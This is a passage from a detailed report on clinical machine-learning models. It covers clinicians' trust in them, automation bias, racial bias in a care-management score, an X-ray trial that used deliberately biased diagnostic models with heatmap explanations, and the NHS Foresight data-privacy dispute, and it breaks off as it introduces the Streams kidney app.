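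Physicians would also look for published validation studies and the opinions of respected colleagues, while patients would look for their clinical team's endorsement. A minority of patients trust faith or hope more than any estimate.

### Fears about a glioblastoma model

Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain cancer that typically kills within 9 to 16 months despite treatment. For *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* (2026), Parsons, Buckley and colleagues interviewed 13 patients, 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons in 2025 about a model that Washington University in St. Louis was developing. The model predicts survival and quality of life from a brain scan and other health data. The researchers told participants that its life expectancy predictions were 90% accurate.

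| Concern about predicting the prognosis | Patients (13) | Caregivers (14) | Neurosurgeons (15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccurate or unsuited to the patient | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Patients could lose hope | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Model is still experimental | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| General reservations or distrust | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Surgeons could rely on it too much | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Could confuse patients and families | 1 | 1 | 3 |

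The surgeons worried most about the training data, as the heart-pump physicians had. One thought that 130 patients could not represent the variety of the disease. Patients and caregivers worried more about how a prediction would affect the person who heard it. One caregiver feared that a patient who expected two years and heard one would "stop fighting". Another wished the family had had the model when they agreed to surgery. They had believed the surgery would add a year of life, but it changed little.

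One neurosurgeon described operating on a young man with a tumour deep in the brain and every unfavourable marker. The surgeon said most hospitals would have refused, but the man lived for more than two years. The surgeon guessed that an algorithm would have given him three to eight months, that he would then have gone without the operation, and that the prediction would have become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". This can happen, as the example of the patient refused ECMO showed. But no model made a prediction for this man, and surgeons may well remember such a patient better than those who had the same operation and died within months.

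Another neurosurgeon would accept an algorithm's poor prognosis as a reason not to operate because it matched the surgeon's own thinking, but would want an explanation if the prediction differed, particularly if it supported more aggressive surgery. This approach is sensible if aggressive surgery is riskier, but a mistaken prediction of early death could pass without much scrutiny.

Only one of the 42 participants, a patient, raised privacy as a concern, and was fairly relaxed about it. The patient trusted the researchers with the data but wondered whether companies might one day use it to set health insurance prices. The interviews focused on predictions and surgery, and the patients came from the university that was building the model, so the study may have missed people with stronger objections. The neurosurgeons' reported concerns did not include privacy, although doctors in Britain have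 objected to other uses of patients' records.

### Changing a treatment before seeing the validation

In interviews, physicians said they would want to know how a model had been validated and whom it had been trained on. Hussain, Lam and colleagues tested what physicians do when they see a prediction before they get that information, in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024). The 32 participants were 16 residents in internal medicine, 13 trainee specialists in blood diseases and cancer, and three fully trained specialists. Each considered 12 versions of a case in which a 62-year-old man had newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and chose between a "red" and a "blue" treatment.

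The physicians first saw results from a simulated randomized trial, which always showed better survival with the red treatment and similar side effects. They chose a treatment, then saw a simulated machine-learning prediction for that patient and chose again. They learned how well the model had performed on outside data, and whether its training data included similar patients, only after this second choice. The table covers the five versions in which the model predicted no survival benefit from red and most physicians switched to blue.

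| Patient met the trial's entry criteria | Training data included similar patients | Side effects predicted by the model | Switched to blue on seeing the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Similar | 66% |
| Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 88% |
| No | Yes | Similar | 56% |
| No | Yes | Worse with red | 72% |
| No | No | Similar | 72% |

In the last version, the physicians then learned that the model had not been trained on patients like this one. Their confidence fell, but only three of the 32 changed their choice. Nine did in another version where the model had the same weakness. The heart-pump physicians had named the relevance of the training data as a main reason to trust a model, but here, learning about the training data often changed physicians' confidence without changing their choice of treatment. One participant found the disclosure reassuring "because it's being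 honest about it".

For three of the patients, the physicians also learned whether the model had reproduced the trial's result in a separate group of patients. Their confidence rose if it had and fell if it hadn't. Yet when asked afterwards, 20 of the 32 physicians could not correctly describe this check, and they seem to have taken it as a pass or fail mark.

Hussain and colleagues see the early switching as a sign of automation bias. That is plausible, but the experiment had no correct treatment, so it can't show that switching was a mistake. When a patient would not have qualified for the trial, a prediction based on similar patients might be the better evidence. The physicians had to choose one of the two treatments. The screen labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's output "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant. All participants were 40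 or younger, and only 11% of those invited took part. Experienced cancer specialists might have given the trial more weight.

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, found that oncologists also changed their survival estimates in response to an algorithm they knew nothing about. The 51 oncologists read about three imaginary patients with advanced lung cancer and estimated how long each would live, before and after seeing a hypothetical algorithm's output. The share of accurate estimates rose from 55% to about 76%.

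The researchers counted a survival estimate as accurate if it was within a third of a benchmark taken from a published index and adjusted on specialists' advice. They also centred the algorithm's ranges on that benchmark, so the algorithm could not be wrong by this measure. The improvement in accuracy therefore measures how far the doctors followed the algorithm, not how well they judged it. They followed it when it gave a range in months, but accuracy barely changed when it only compared the patient with the doctor's other patients.

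The new estimates had almost no effect on what the doctors recommended. The share who would refer the patient to palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and distress, changed by 0.7 percentage points, and the share who would discuss the patient's wishes for future care changed by 1.3 points. Guidelines already favour both for advanced lung cancer, so many of the doctors may have recommended them whatever the prognosis.

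### Reminders to talk about patients' wishes

A trial at the University of Pennsylvania, by contrast, changed what doctors did but did not measure what they believed. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) wanted oncologists to hold more "serious illness conversations", in which patients discuss their understanding of the illness and what matters to them. Most patients with cancer die without a record of such a conversation.

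The trial began in June 2019 with 78 clinicians at nine cancer clinics. All the clinics started with usual care, and the researchers randomized the order in which they began receiving the prompts. Each Thursday, clinicians got an email showing how many conversations they had held compared with their peers. The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest risk of dying within 180 days according to a model, provided that risk was at least 10%. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider a conversation, unless the clinician had opted out or had held one in the past two months.

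In the first 16 weeks, the share of visits by high-risk patients that led to a documented serious illness conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks and covered 20,506 patients.

| | Usual care | With prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits by high-risk patients with a conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
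| Visits by other patients with a conversation | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Patients who died: conversation on record | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Patients who died: cancer drugs in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Patients who died: intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Patients who died: enrolled in a hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The trial is good evidence that the prompts led to more conversations. A clinician could respond to them without believing the prediction, or even knowing what it was. The list identified patients "who may benefit" from a conversation and showed whether they had already had one, but the researchers don't mention that it displayed a probability. Some clinicians may have agreed that the patient was likely to die soon, while others may have wanted to catch up with their colleagues or needed a reminder. Manz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects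 of the model, the emails and the texts.

Conversations also tripled among patients the model had not flagged. The researchers suggest that clinicians had got used to thinking about the risk of death. The emails may also have contributed, since they included counts of conversations with any patient. However, clinicians had already been receiving a simpler comparison with their peers for about a year.

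The low response is just as hard to interpret. More than 86% of visits by high-risk patients still included no recorded conversation. Clinicians may have doubted the prediction, run out of time, or talked to the patient without using the form the researchers counted.

By the end of follow-up, 35% of the patients the model flagged as high-risk had died, compared with 3.4% of the others. But about two in three flagged patients were still alive, and 44% of all the deaths were among patients without a flag. A clinician who saw these outcomes and expected a flag to mean that the patient was dying would have lost confidence in a model that was working reasonably well.

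The fall in cancer treatment near the end of life is less certain than the rise in conversations. Only 24 patients in the usual-care group had received cancer drugs in their last 14 days. In the raw figures, the odds of such treatment were about 30% lower with the prompts, but after adjustment for clinic and period they were 75% lower, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. Among high-risk patients alone, the difference was not statistically significant.

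*Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* sets out the plan for a later trial that compares prompts to clinicians, prompts to patients, both, and neither. It includes 166 clinicians and about 5,500 patients whom an algorithm has classed as high-risk. This design can show whom it is best to prompt, but not whether the prediction adds anything to the reminder. To test that, researchers could first ask clinicians for their own forecasts, as City of Hope did, and then randomize whether reminders cover the patients the clinician was worried about or those the model had flagged.

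## Biased models: a care-management score and a chest X-ray experiment

A model can predict well on average and still be biased, meaning that it errs systematically for one group, such as Black patients, people over 80, or patients whose X-rays a hospital has processed in a particular way. This is a fault of the model, unlike automation bias, which is a habit of its users. Detecting a biased model requires comparing many patients from one group with many from another, which clinicians who check a model against their own patients can rarely do.

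### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Many American health systems run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help with coordinating their care. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose patients. By industry estimates, these scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white.

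The software calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it sent extra information to their own doctors and asked whether the programme would help.

If the score measured need, patients with the same score would be about equally ill, whatever their race.

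| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost of care the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost of care the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Their blood pressure was higher, their diabetes less well controlled and their kidneys in worse condition. The researchers calculated that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates. But the two groups cost about the same to treat, because the developers had trained the score to predict cost.

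Cost was a reasonable thing to predict. Sicker people generally need more care, insurers record spending accurately, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used scores by how well they predicted cost. However, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, but insured people can still lack transport to a clinic or time off work. Black patients may also trust doctors less, for understandable historical reasons, and doctors may treat them differently. Whatever the causes, a score that accurately predicted spending would understate how sick Black patients were.

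To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking. They swapped healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target, the outcome a model learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

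| Target | Share of the top 3% who were Black | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets were defensible by the usual measures of performance, yet the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients at the top of the list. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because a condition generally enters the record only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Patients who see doctors less often may therefore be sicker than their records suggest, and the true gap could be wider than the measured one.

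The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. It had no contact with the researchers until they had finished their study. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the prediction target to a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A model's inputs can introduce a similar error. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None is relevant to stroke, but all are common in the records of people who use a lot of health care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the care-management score to examine how the choice of inputs affects who gets help when the target is biased.

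### What the doctors corrected

Doctors could have corrected the score's mistakes, since they knew the patients and the hospital asked for their opinion on everyone who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles. To see how much they had corrected, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen in other ways.

| How the places were filled | Share who were Black | Share of all active chronic conditions |
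| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Worst predicted health among all patients | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the correction, since the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance. Judging by the last column, the patients who enrolled also had no more chronic illness than patients chosen at random from people with similar scores.

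The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because the simulations ignore that enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had continuous insurance. Doctors may also have picked the patients who seemed most likely to benefit, who are not always those with the most diagnoses. But if doctors' knowledge of their patients were a good defence against bias, it should have moved enrolment much further towards the sicker patients, many of whom were Black.

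### Why one doctor would hardly notice

Suppose a family doctor at this hospital has 2,000 patients. About 60 of them score above the 97th percentile, and about 11 of those are Black and 49 white. On average, Black patients with scores this high have one more chronic condition than white patients. But the number of conditions varies a great deal among people with the same score. If the standard deviation is 2.5 conditions (an invented figure), there is about a 12% chance that the doctor's 11 Black patients will be no sicker on average than the 49 white ones, and only about a one-in-five chance that the difference will be statistically significant. To have a good chance of detecting it, the doctor would need about 100 patients of each race with similar scores, and would have to think of counting their illnesses.

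Personal validation, or checking scores against one's own judgment of each patient, wouldn't prompt a doctor to compare the number of chronic conditions in Black and white patients. A high score seems right for a white patient with four chronic conditions, and also for a Black patient with five. Every patient with a high score is plainly ill, so the doctor agrees with the score each time. The patients whose scores are too low are further down the list, and the hospital never asks the doctor about those below the 55th percentile.

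Waiting to see what patients cost wouldn't reveal the bias either. Their costs roughly match the score's predictions, and a hospital that checked this separately for each race would find the score well calibrated. To detect the bias, the hospital would have to compare the score with how ill the patients are.

The clinician's impression may also share the model's error. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin, whose accuracy varies between racial groups. A deterioration model that uses a misleadingly normal reading will underestimate the patient's risk, and a nurse who checks the prediction against the bedside monitor will see the same reading and find that the two agree.

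The researchers did not name the product or its developer, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. A doctor who read about the study in 2019 therefore could not have learned from it whether their hospital used the score.

### Nine patients with respiratory failure

The care-management score was unintentionally biased, and the doctors who used it received no explanation of how it worked. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, deliberately built biased models and tested whether explanations helped clinicians recognize them. American regulators had recommended that software of this kind show its reasoning so that clinicians could check it.

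The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who cared for hospital patients in 13 states. Each read up to nine descriptions of people with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The descriptions included symptoms, physical examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient could have more than one cause.

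Participants assessed the first two patients without help, to set a baseline, and the next six with an AI that scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. For three of those six patients the scores came from a standard model, and for the other three from a biased one. Participants did not know which model they were seeing. According to The Hospitalist, a ninth patient came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

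The trial's registration, reproduced on the website Syfrah, describes the three biased models. One always gave a high score for pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high score for heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The third always gave a high score for COPD if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each participant saw only one of these models, which gave standard scores for the other two diagnoses.

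Half of the participants also saw an explanation whenever a score was above 50. It was a heatmap laid over the X-ray, with colours marking the areas that had most affected the score.

| | Accuracy | Change from baseline (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
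| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The standard model improved clinicians' accuracy slightly, while the biased models reduced it much more. The Hospitalist reports that most of the drop came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted diagnoses the patients did not have. Each biased model was wrong about only one of the three diagnoses. If the 11.3-point drop is an average over all three, as the registration's definition of accuracy suggests, accuracy on the affected diagnosis may have fallen by 30 points or more.

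A biased model can still raise clinicians' average accuracy. In the trial, without heatmaps, clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 points with a normal model and fell by 11.3 points with a biased one. If a model is biased for a share f of a hospital's patients and works normally for the rest, the average change on these figures is 2.9 × (1 − f) − 11.3 × f points, which stays positive until f reaches about 20%. If the bias affected one patient in ten, average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points. The hospital would probably report a success, even though its clinicians had become about 11 points less accurate for that tenth of their patients.

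Participants judged written cases in an online survey. Half of them were under 35, and each saw only two patients for the baseline. On a ward, clinicians could examine the patient again or ask for another test. They would also see the same model fault in far more than three patients, but spread over months and mixed in with other cases.

The trial covered only bias that makes a score too high. Jenna Wiens gave an example of the opposite bias in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn that women are at lower risk. Its scores for women would then be misleadingly low, as the care-management scores were for Black patients. In the trial, low scores came without a heatmap, so clinicians would have had nothing to check.

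### Heatmaps that pointed at bones

The researchers had expected the heatmaps to help because the mistakes were so visible. The pneumonia model actually estimated age, and this was apparent in its heatmaps. The University of Michigan published one that highlights the collarbones, ribs and spine but not the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. A heatmap from the standard model, published by Michigan Engineering, highlights areas inside the lungs of a patient who did have pneumonia.

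Heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with a confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but heatmaps are unlikely to recover most of the 11.3 points.

Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and its purpose. That seems right, and heatmaps make it difficult because they show where the model found something but not what it found or why that mattered. A doctor who sees a bright collarbone may conclude that the software is using age instead of signs of infection, or merely that the colouring is imprecise. The second conclusion is natural for someone who has seen only a few heatmaps. For the model that responded to a filter, it is hard to see what a heatmap could have highlighted, since a filter alters the whole image.

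The clinicians may not have been looking for this kind of fault. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the participants had not known that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. A model that exaggerates a real pattern will also often match the clinician's own impression. Pneumonia is common in people over 80, for example, so a high score for an 85-year-old fits what a doctor already believes. The same is true of heart failure in someone with obesity.

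The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers note that clinicians with other training might have understood the explanations better. A radiologist would presumably be more surprised than a ward doctor to see a pneumonia score depend on the spine, but most doctors who receive such scores on the wards are not radiologists.

### Explanations that clinicians liked

Clinicians generally speak more favorably of explanations than these results would suggest. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a 2026 review, still treats explanations as necessary for winning clinicians' trust. Two recent sets of interviews may explain why explanations can raise trust without doing much to help clinicians spot a faulty model.

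Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, using some questions adapted from the CONCERN interviews. None had used an AI warning system at work. They looked at a prototype that forecasts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score. For each patient, two standard methods of explaining the prediction gave different lists of reasons. In one case, the vital sign that later set off the alarm was at the top of one list and missing from the other.

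The contradiction hardly bothered the clinicians. One doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. Six of the 14 said an accurate prediction mattered more than an accurate explanation, and one nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". They planned to examine the patient and work out the cause themselves.

This is sensible when the alert is right, as it always was in the interviews, because Rahman and her team chose only correct predictions. They wanted to know whether a poor explanation would put clinicians off a good prediction. The interviews therefore can't show whether an explanation would help anyone reject a bad one. But they do suggest a problem. If two explanations of the same prediction disagree, at least one is misleading or incomplete about what the model did, so a clinician who is content with either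 is not using the explanation to check the model.

Twelve of the 14 also said they trusted a system more when it agreed with their own thinking. One doctor preferred an explanation because it "fits with my ground truth". Like the heart-pump physician who wanted a model to use the variables doctors rely on, these doctors could favour a model that shares their mistakes.

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for a Danish online therapy service. The psychologists tried a model that uses questionnaire answers to predict which of four treatment programmes suits a patient: depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a single phobia. The screen showed how uncertain each prediction was and which answers counted for and against it, grouped into the questionnaire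 totals that psychologists already use.

They found this helpful. The display of uncertainty matched their experience that many patients are ambiguous, and the reasons for and against resembled how they reasoned themselves. Even so, they would rely on the model only for low-risk work such as preparing for an interview, and only if it flagged any risk of suicide. They also wanted regular figures on its performance.

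The model had learned from 1,068 earlier patients to predict which treatment the clinic's psychologists would choose. Suppose the psychologists tended to mistake panic disorder for depression in older patients. The model would learn the same mistake, and its explanations would look convincing to the psychologists it had learned from. Kelly and colleagues used four invented patients and did not set out to test for such errors. Kelly had also helped build the model, which may have made the psychologists judge it more kindly.

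Kelly and colleagues cite a systematic review in which clear, relevant explanations tended to raise clinicians' trust, while confusing ones had no effect or lowered it. These findings don't show whether the trust was deserved. In the X-ray trial, the same kind of heatmap accompanied a small gain when the model was good but gave almost no protection when it was bad.

Explanations may be more useful to people who study a model than to those who treat patients with it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, a 2024 review, describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a great many variables. One of its strong predictors turned out to be a visit from a priest. A doctor at the bedside might find that reasonable, since priests visit the dying. But someone reviewing the whole model would realize that its predictions could go wrong in a hospital with different visiting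 habits, or for patients who would never ask for a priest.

### Testing group by group

Subgroup testing measures a model's performance separately in each group of patients. A hospital takes past records with known outcomes, divides the patients by race, sex, age or anything else that might matter, and calculates the same performance measures for each group.

Suppose a hospital has 300 patients with sepsis a year, 30 of them from a minority group. Its model catches 80% of cases in the majority and 60% in the minority, so overall sensitivity is 78%, which looks fine. With one year of records, the hospital has slightly more than a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the groups. With three years, the chance is about 96%. A doctor who treats five of the minority patients in a year can expect the model to catch three of them, compared with four at the majority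 rate, and is very unlikely to see one extra miss as a sign of bias.

The hospital also has to decide which figures should be equal across groups. Positive predictive value depends on how common a condition is, so a model can have the same error rates in two groups while its alerts are right more often in one than in the other. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, an alert is right 20% of the time in a group where 3% develop sepsis and 34% of the time in a group where 6% do. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) explain that a model can have both equal error rates and equal predictive values only in special cases, such as when its predictions are perfect or the condition is equally common in each group. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a model is unfair, and a developer who wants to pass can look for a measure on which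 the model does well.

The model's purpose can determine which measure to compare. A hospital checking a sepsis alert might start with sensitivity, because the main worry is a missed case. Obermeyer and colleagues compared how ill patients with the same score were, because the score was supposed to find the people who needed the most help.

Their study also shows that the test must not simply reuse the model's own target, because the care-management score would have passed a subgroup test against cost. The checklist that describes the stroke model includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, and *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, advises them to ask what the model predicted and "how was the label defined". Clinicians are well placed to answer this because they know what a bill or a diagnosis code leaves out. They need to ask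 only once, before the hospital adopts the tool, but vigilance at the bedside cannot make up for failing to ask.

For some conditions, a better target is hard to find. The first Epic Sepsis Model, for example, was trained on the time of treatment. If clinicians recognized sepsis later in one group of patients, a model trained this way would learn the delay, and testing it against the same records would not reveal it.

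*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for comparing targets with little data. It is based on how readily a model can learn from each group's records. The researchers tested it on the care-management case with 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, and report that it identified the least biased of the three targets. That sample is small enough for many hospitals. But the researchers already knew which answer to expect, and the method can only compare recorded outcomes.

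A model that leaves out race still needs to be tested for racial bias. The care-management score did not use race, but other information in the claims was correlated with it. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that most data carry traces of past discrimination, so removing race does not remove all of them. A hospital can test for racial bias only if it has recorded its patients' race.

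Subgroup testing finds bias only in the groups that someone thinks to compare, and few hospitals would have thought to group patients by the filter applied to their X-rays. Explanations could suggest which groups to test. A developer who saw a hundred pneumonia heatmaps centred on the bones would have good reason to test the model by age. Clinicians' suspicions can also suggest groups to test. A nurse who feels that a score is always too low for one kind of patient can't prove it from her own cases, but the hospital can check it in an afternoon if it has the records.

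Without such figures, a clinician who worries about bias can either discount the model for everyone, losing its benefit for the patients for whom it works well, or guess which patients it works badly for. If she knew that the pneumonia score ran high in people over 80, she could ignore it for them, or the hospital could stop displaying it. The participants in the X-ray trial had no warning that specific, so the trial can't show how much such a warning would have helped.

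The people who could run these tests often lack the data they need. Obermeyer and colleagues had the score's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health, which they describe as a rare opportunity because companies usually keep such algorithms to themselves. According to *Research Insights*, a summary by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, they then offered to help remove bias from other health care algorithms for free. They could not publish the patients' records, which are protected health information, so they released an artificial dataset with similar properties. A single hospital has too few cases to test a model reliably on small groups of patients, so hospitals would have to combine their records. Those records include race and diagnoses, which are among the details patients may least want shared.

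## Patient privacy: Foresight and Streams in the British health service

Hospitals that pool records to test a model for bias have to consider whether patients agreed to that use. Privacy is about which records went into a model or an app, what permission covered them, who can see them and where they end up. It is separate from accuracy and bias. A model may predict well even if nobody had permission to use the records it was built on, so a clinician cannot judge privacy by comparing its predictions with patients she knows.

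Clinicians know what patients have been promised, often because they made the promises themselves. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), family doctors objected to a model called Foresight before they could try it. Some years earlier, doctors and nurses at a London hospital had praised a kidney app called Streams, although the hospital had broken data protection law while testing it.

### The records behind Foresight

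Foresight learns to predict the next item in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word in a sentence. In the presentation *Foresight*, Ellershaw (2025), one of the researchers, describes how they turn a patient's record into a sequence of fixed facts, markers for time and age, and codes for medical events. To estimate a risk, the researchers have the model continue the sequence many times and count how often the event appears. If 12 of 100 simulated futures include a heart attack, the estimated risk is 12%.

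An earlier version, *Foresight* (2022), learned from the text of hospital records, and five clinicians tested it on simulated patients. The national version, by researchers at University College London and King's College London, is far larger. It was trained on more than 10 billion events from about 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023, or roughly 175 events per person, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The researchers worked inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system that approved researchers log in to. They can't remove anything from it without a check. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the records or the model.

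NHS England's description mentions hospital admissions, vaccinations and "other medical records". *CCU078*, the project's register entry, kept by the charity Health Data Research UK, lists 29 datasets, including maternity care, mental health services, talking therapies, prescriptions and deaths. They also include the records that general practitioners (GPs) had supplied for pandemic planning and research.

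### What the GPs objected to

The GPs objected to the use of this last dataset. A joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said it had not known that data collected for Covid-19 research was being used to train an AI model. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), the committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college, said in an RCGP statement (2025) that GPs wanted to be sure "data isn't being used beyond its scope".

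Neither body claimed that Foresight's predictions were wrong or biased. GPs had no predictions to judge, but they had a legal reason to care. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each practice is the "data controller" for its patients' records, so its partners decide what to share and are legally responsible for it. A patient who feels misled is also likely to complain to the practice, which may never have heard of the project.

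NHS England replied that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement behind the project. This was true, but the agreement covered a whole programme of research on Covid and heart disease. Baroness Merron, a health minister, described the agreement's history in two written answers to Parliament. *Medical Records* (2025) lists the reviews and acknowledges that the independent data advisory groups had not looked at individual projects. *NHS* (2025) explains that each project instead needed approval from the programme's board and from the NHS representative on it.

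| Body | Overall agreement | Foresight itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GP advisory group | Gave advice in June 2020 and July 2021 | Not consulted again before approval |
| NHS Digital's independent data advisers | Eight reviews, 2020 to 2022 | No review |
| Programme's board, with an NHS representative | Ran projects under it | Approved in December 2023 |
| NHS England's Advisory Group for Data | Told of an amendment in February 2024 | Received an update in May 2025, after the launch |

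Minutes published by the National Data Guardian (2025), who advises the health service on confidentiality, show that nobody had discussed Foresight with her office either by 13 May 2025, six days after the public launch.

It is less clear whether Foresight counted as Covid research. The researchers argued in their register entry that pandemic models had answered single, narrow questions, such as the risk of death after admission with Covid, and that a general model could adapt quickly to the next pandemic. Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) also described the pilot as limited to Covid research. But in the same entry the researchers also promised benefits from "a single model for all diseases in all individuals", including screening and simulated drug trials. A patient told in 2020 that her GP record would help with the pandemic would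 probably not have expected it to be used this way. NHS England's *AGD minutes, 15th May 2025* (2025) record that NHS England staff called this use of data "novel".

### The pause and what followed

NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May 2025, and its data protection officer began a review. According to *AGD minutes, 5th June 2025* (2025), NHS England had already told the researchers that they could start no new projects under the agreement. Dozens of other projects under the agreement continued. Projects still awaiting approval went to the Advisory Group for Data, which declined to support most of them, as the campaign group medConfidential points out in its complaint to the regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). This suggests that the programme's board had applied a looser standard, though it doesn't show that Foresight would have failed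 the same review.

The outcome of the review is less clear. NHS England's *AGD minutes, 7th August 2025* (2025) mention a spoken update on Foresight in a confidential session, but no decision. *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), a log entry from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), shows that in September the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. The entry contains no ruling. medConfidential's *Annex 1* (2026) states that Foresight "collapsed", but the group had campaigned against the project. NHS England's page, last edited in July 2025, describes it as paused. The pause was a precaution and does not prove that the project broke the law.

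medConfidential's *A Warning for Experts by Experience* reports that in February 2026 the health secretary issued a direction allowing the pandemic dataset of GP records to be used for other purposes, with patients' GP opt-outs still in force. This may make a future project like Foresight easier to authorize, but it doesn't resolve the GPs' complaint that nobody had told them or their patients what was happening.

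### Streams: a fixed rule and 1.6 million records

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, built Streams with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals. The app sent doctors and nurses a phone alert when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal if staff miss it.

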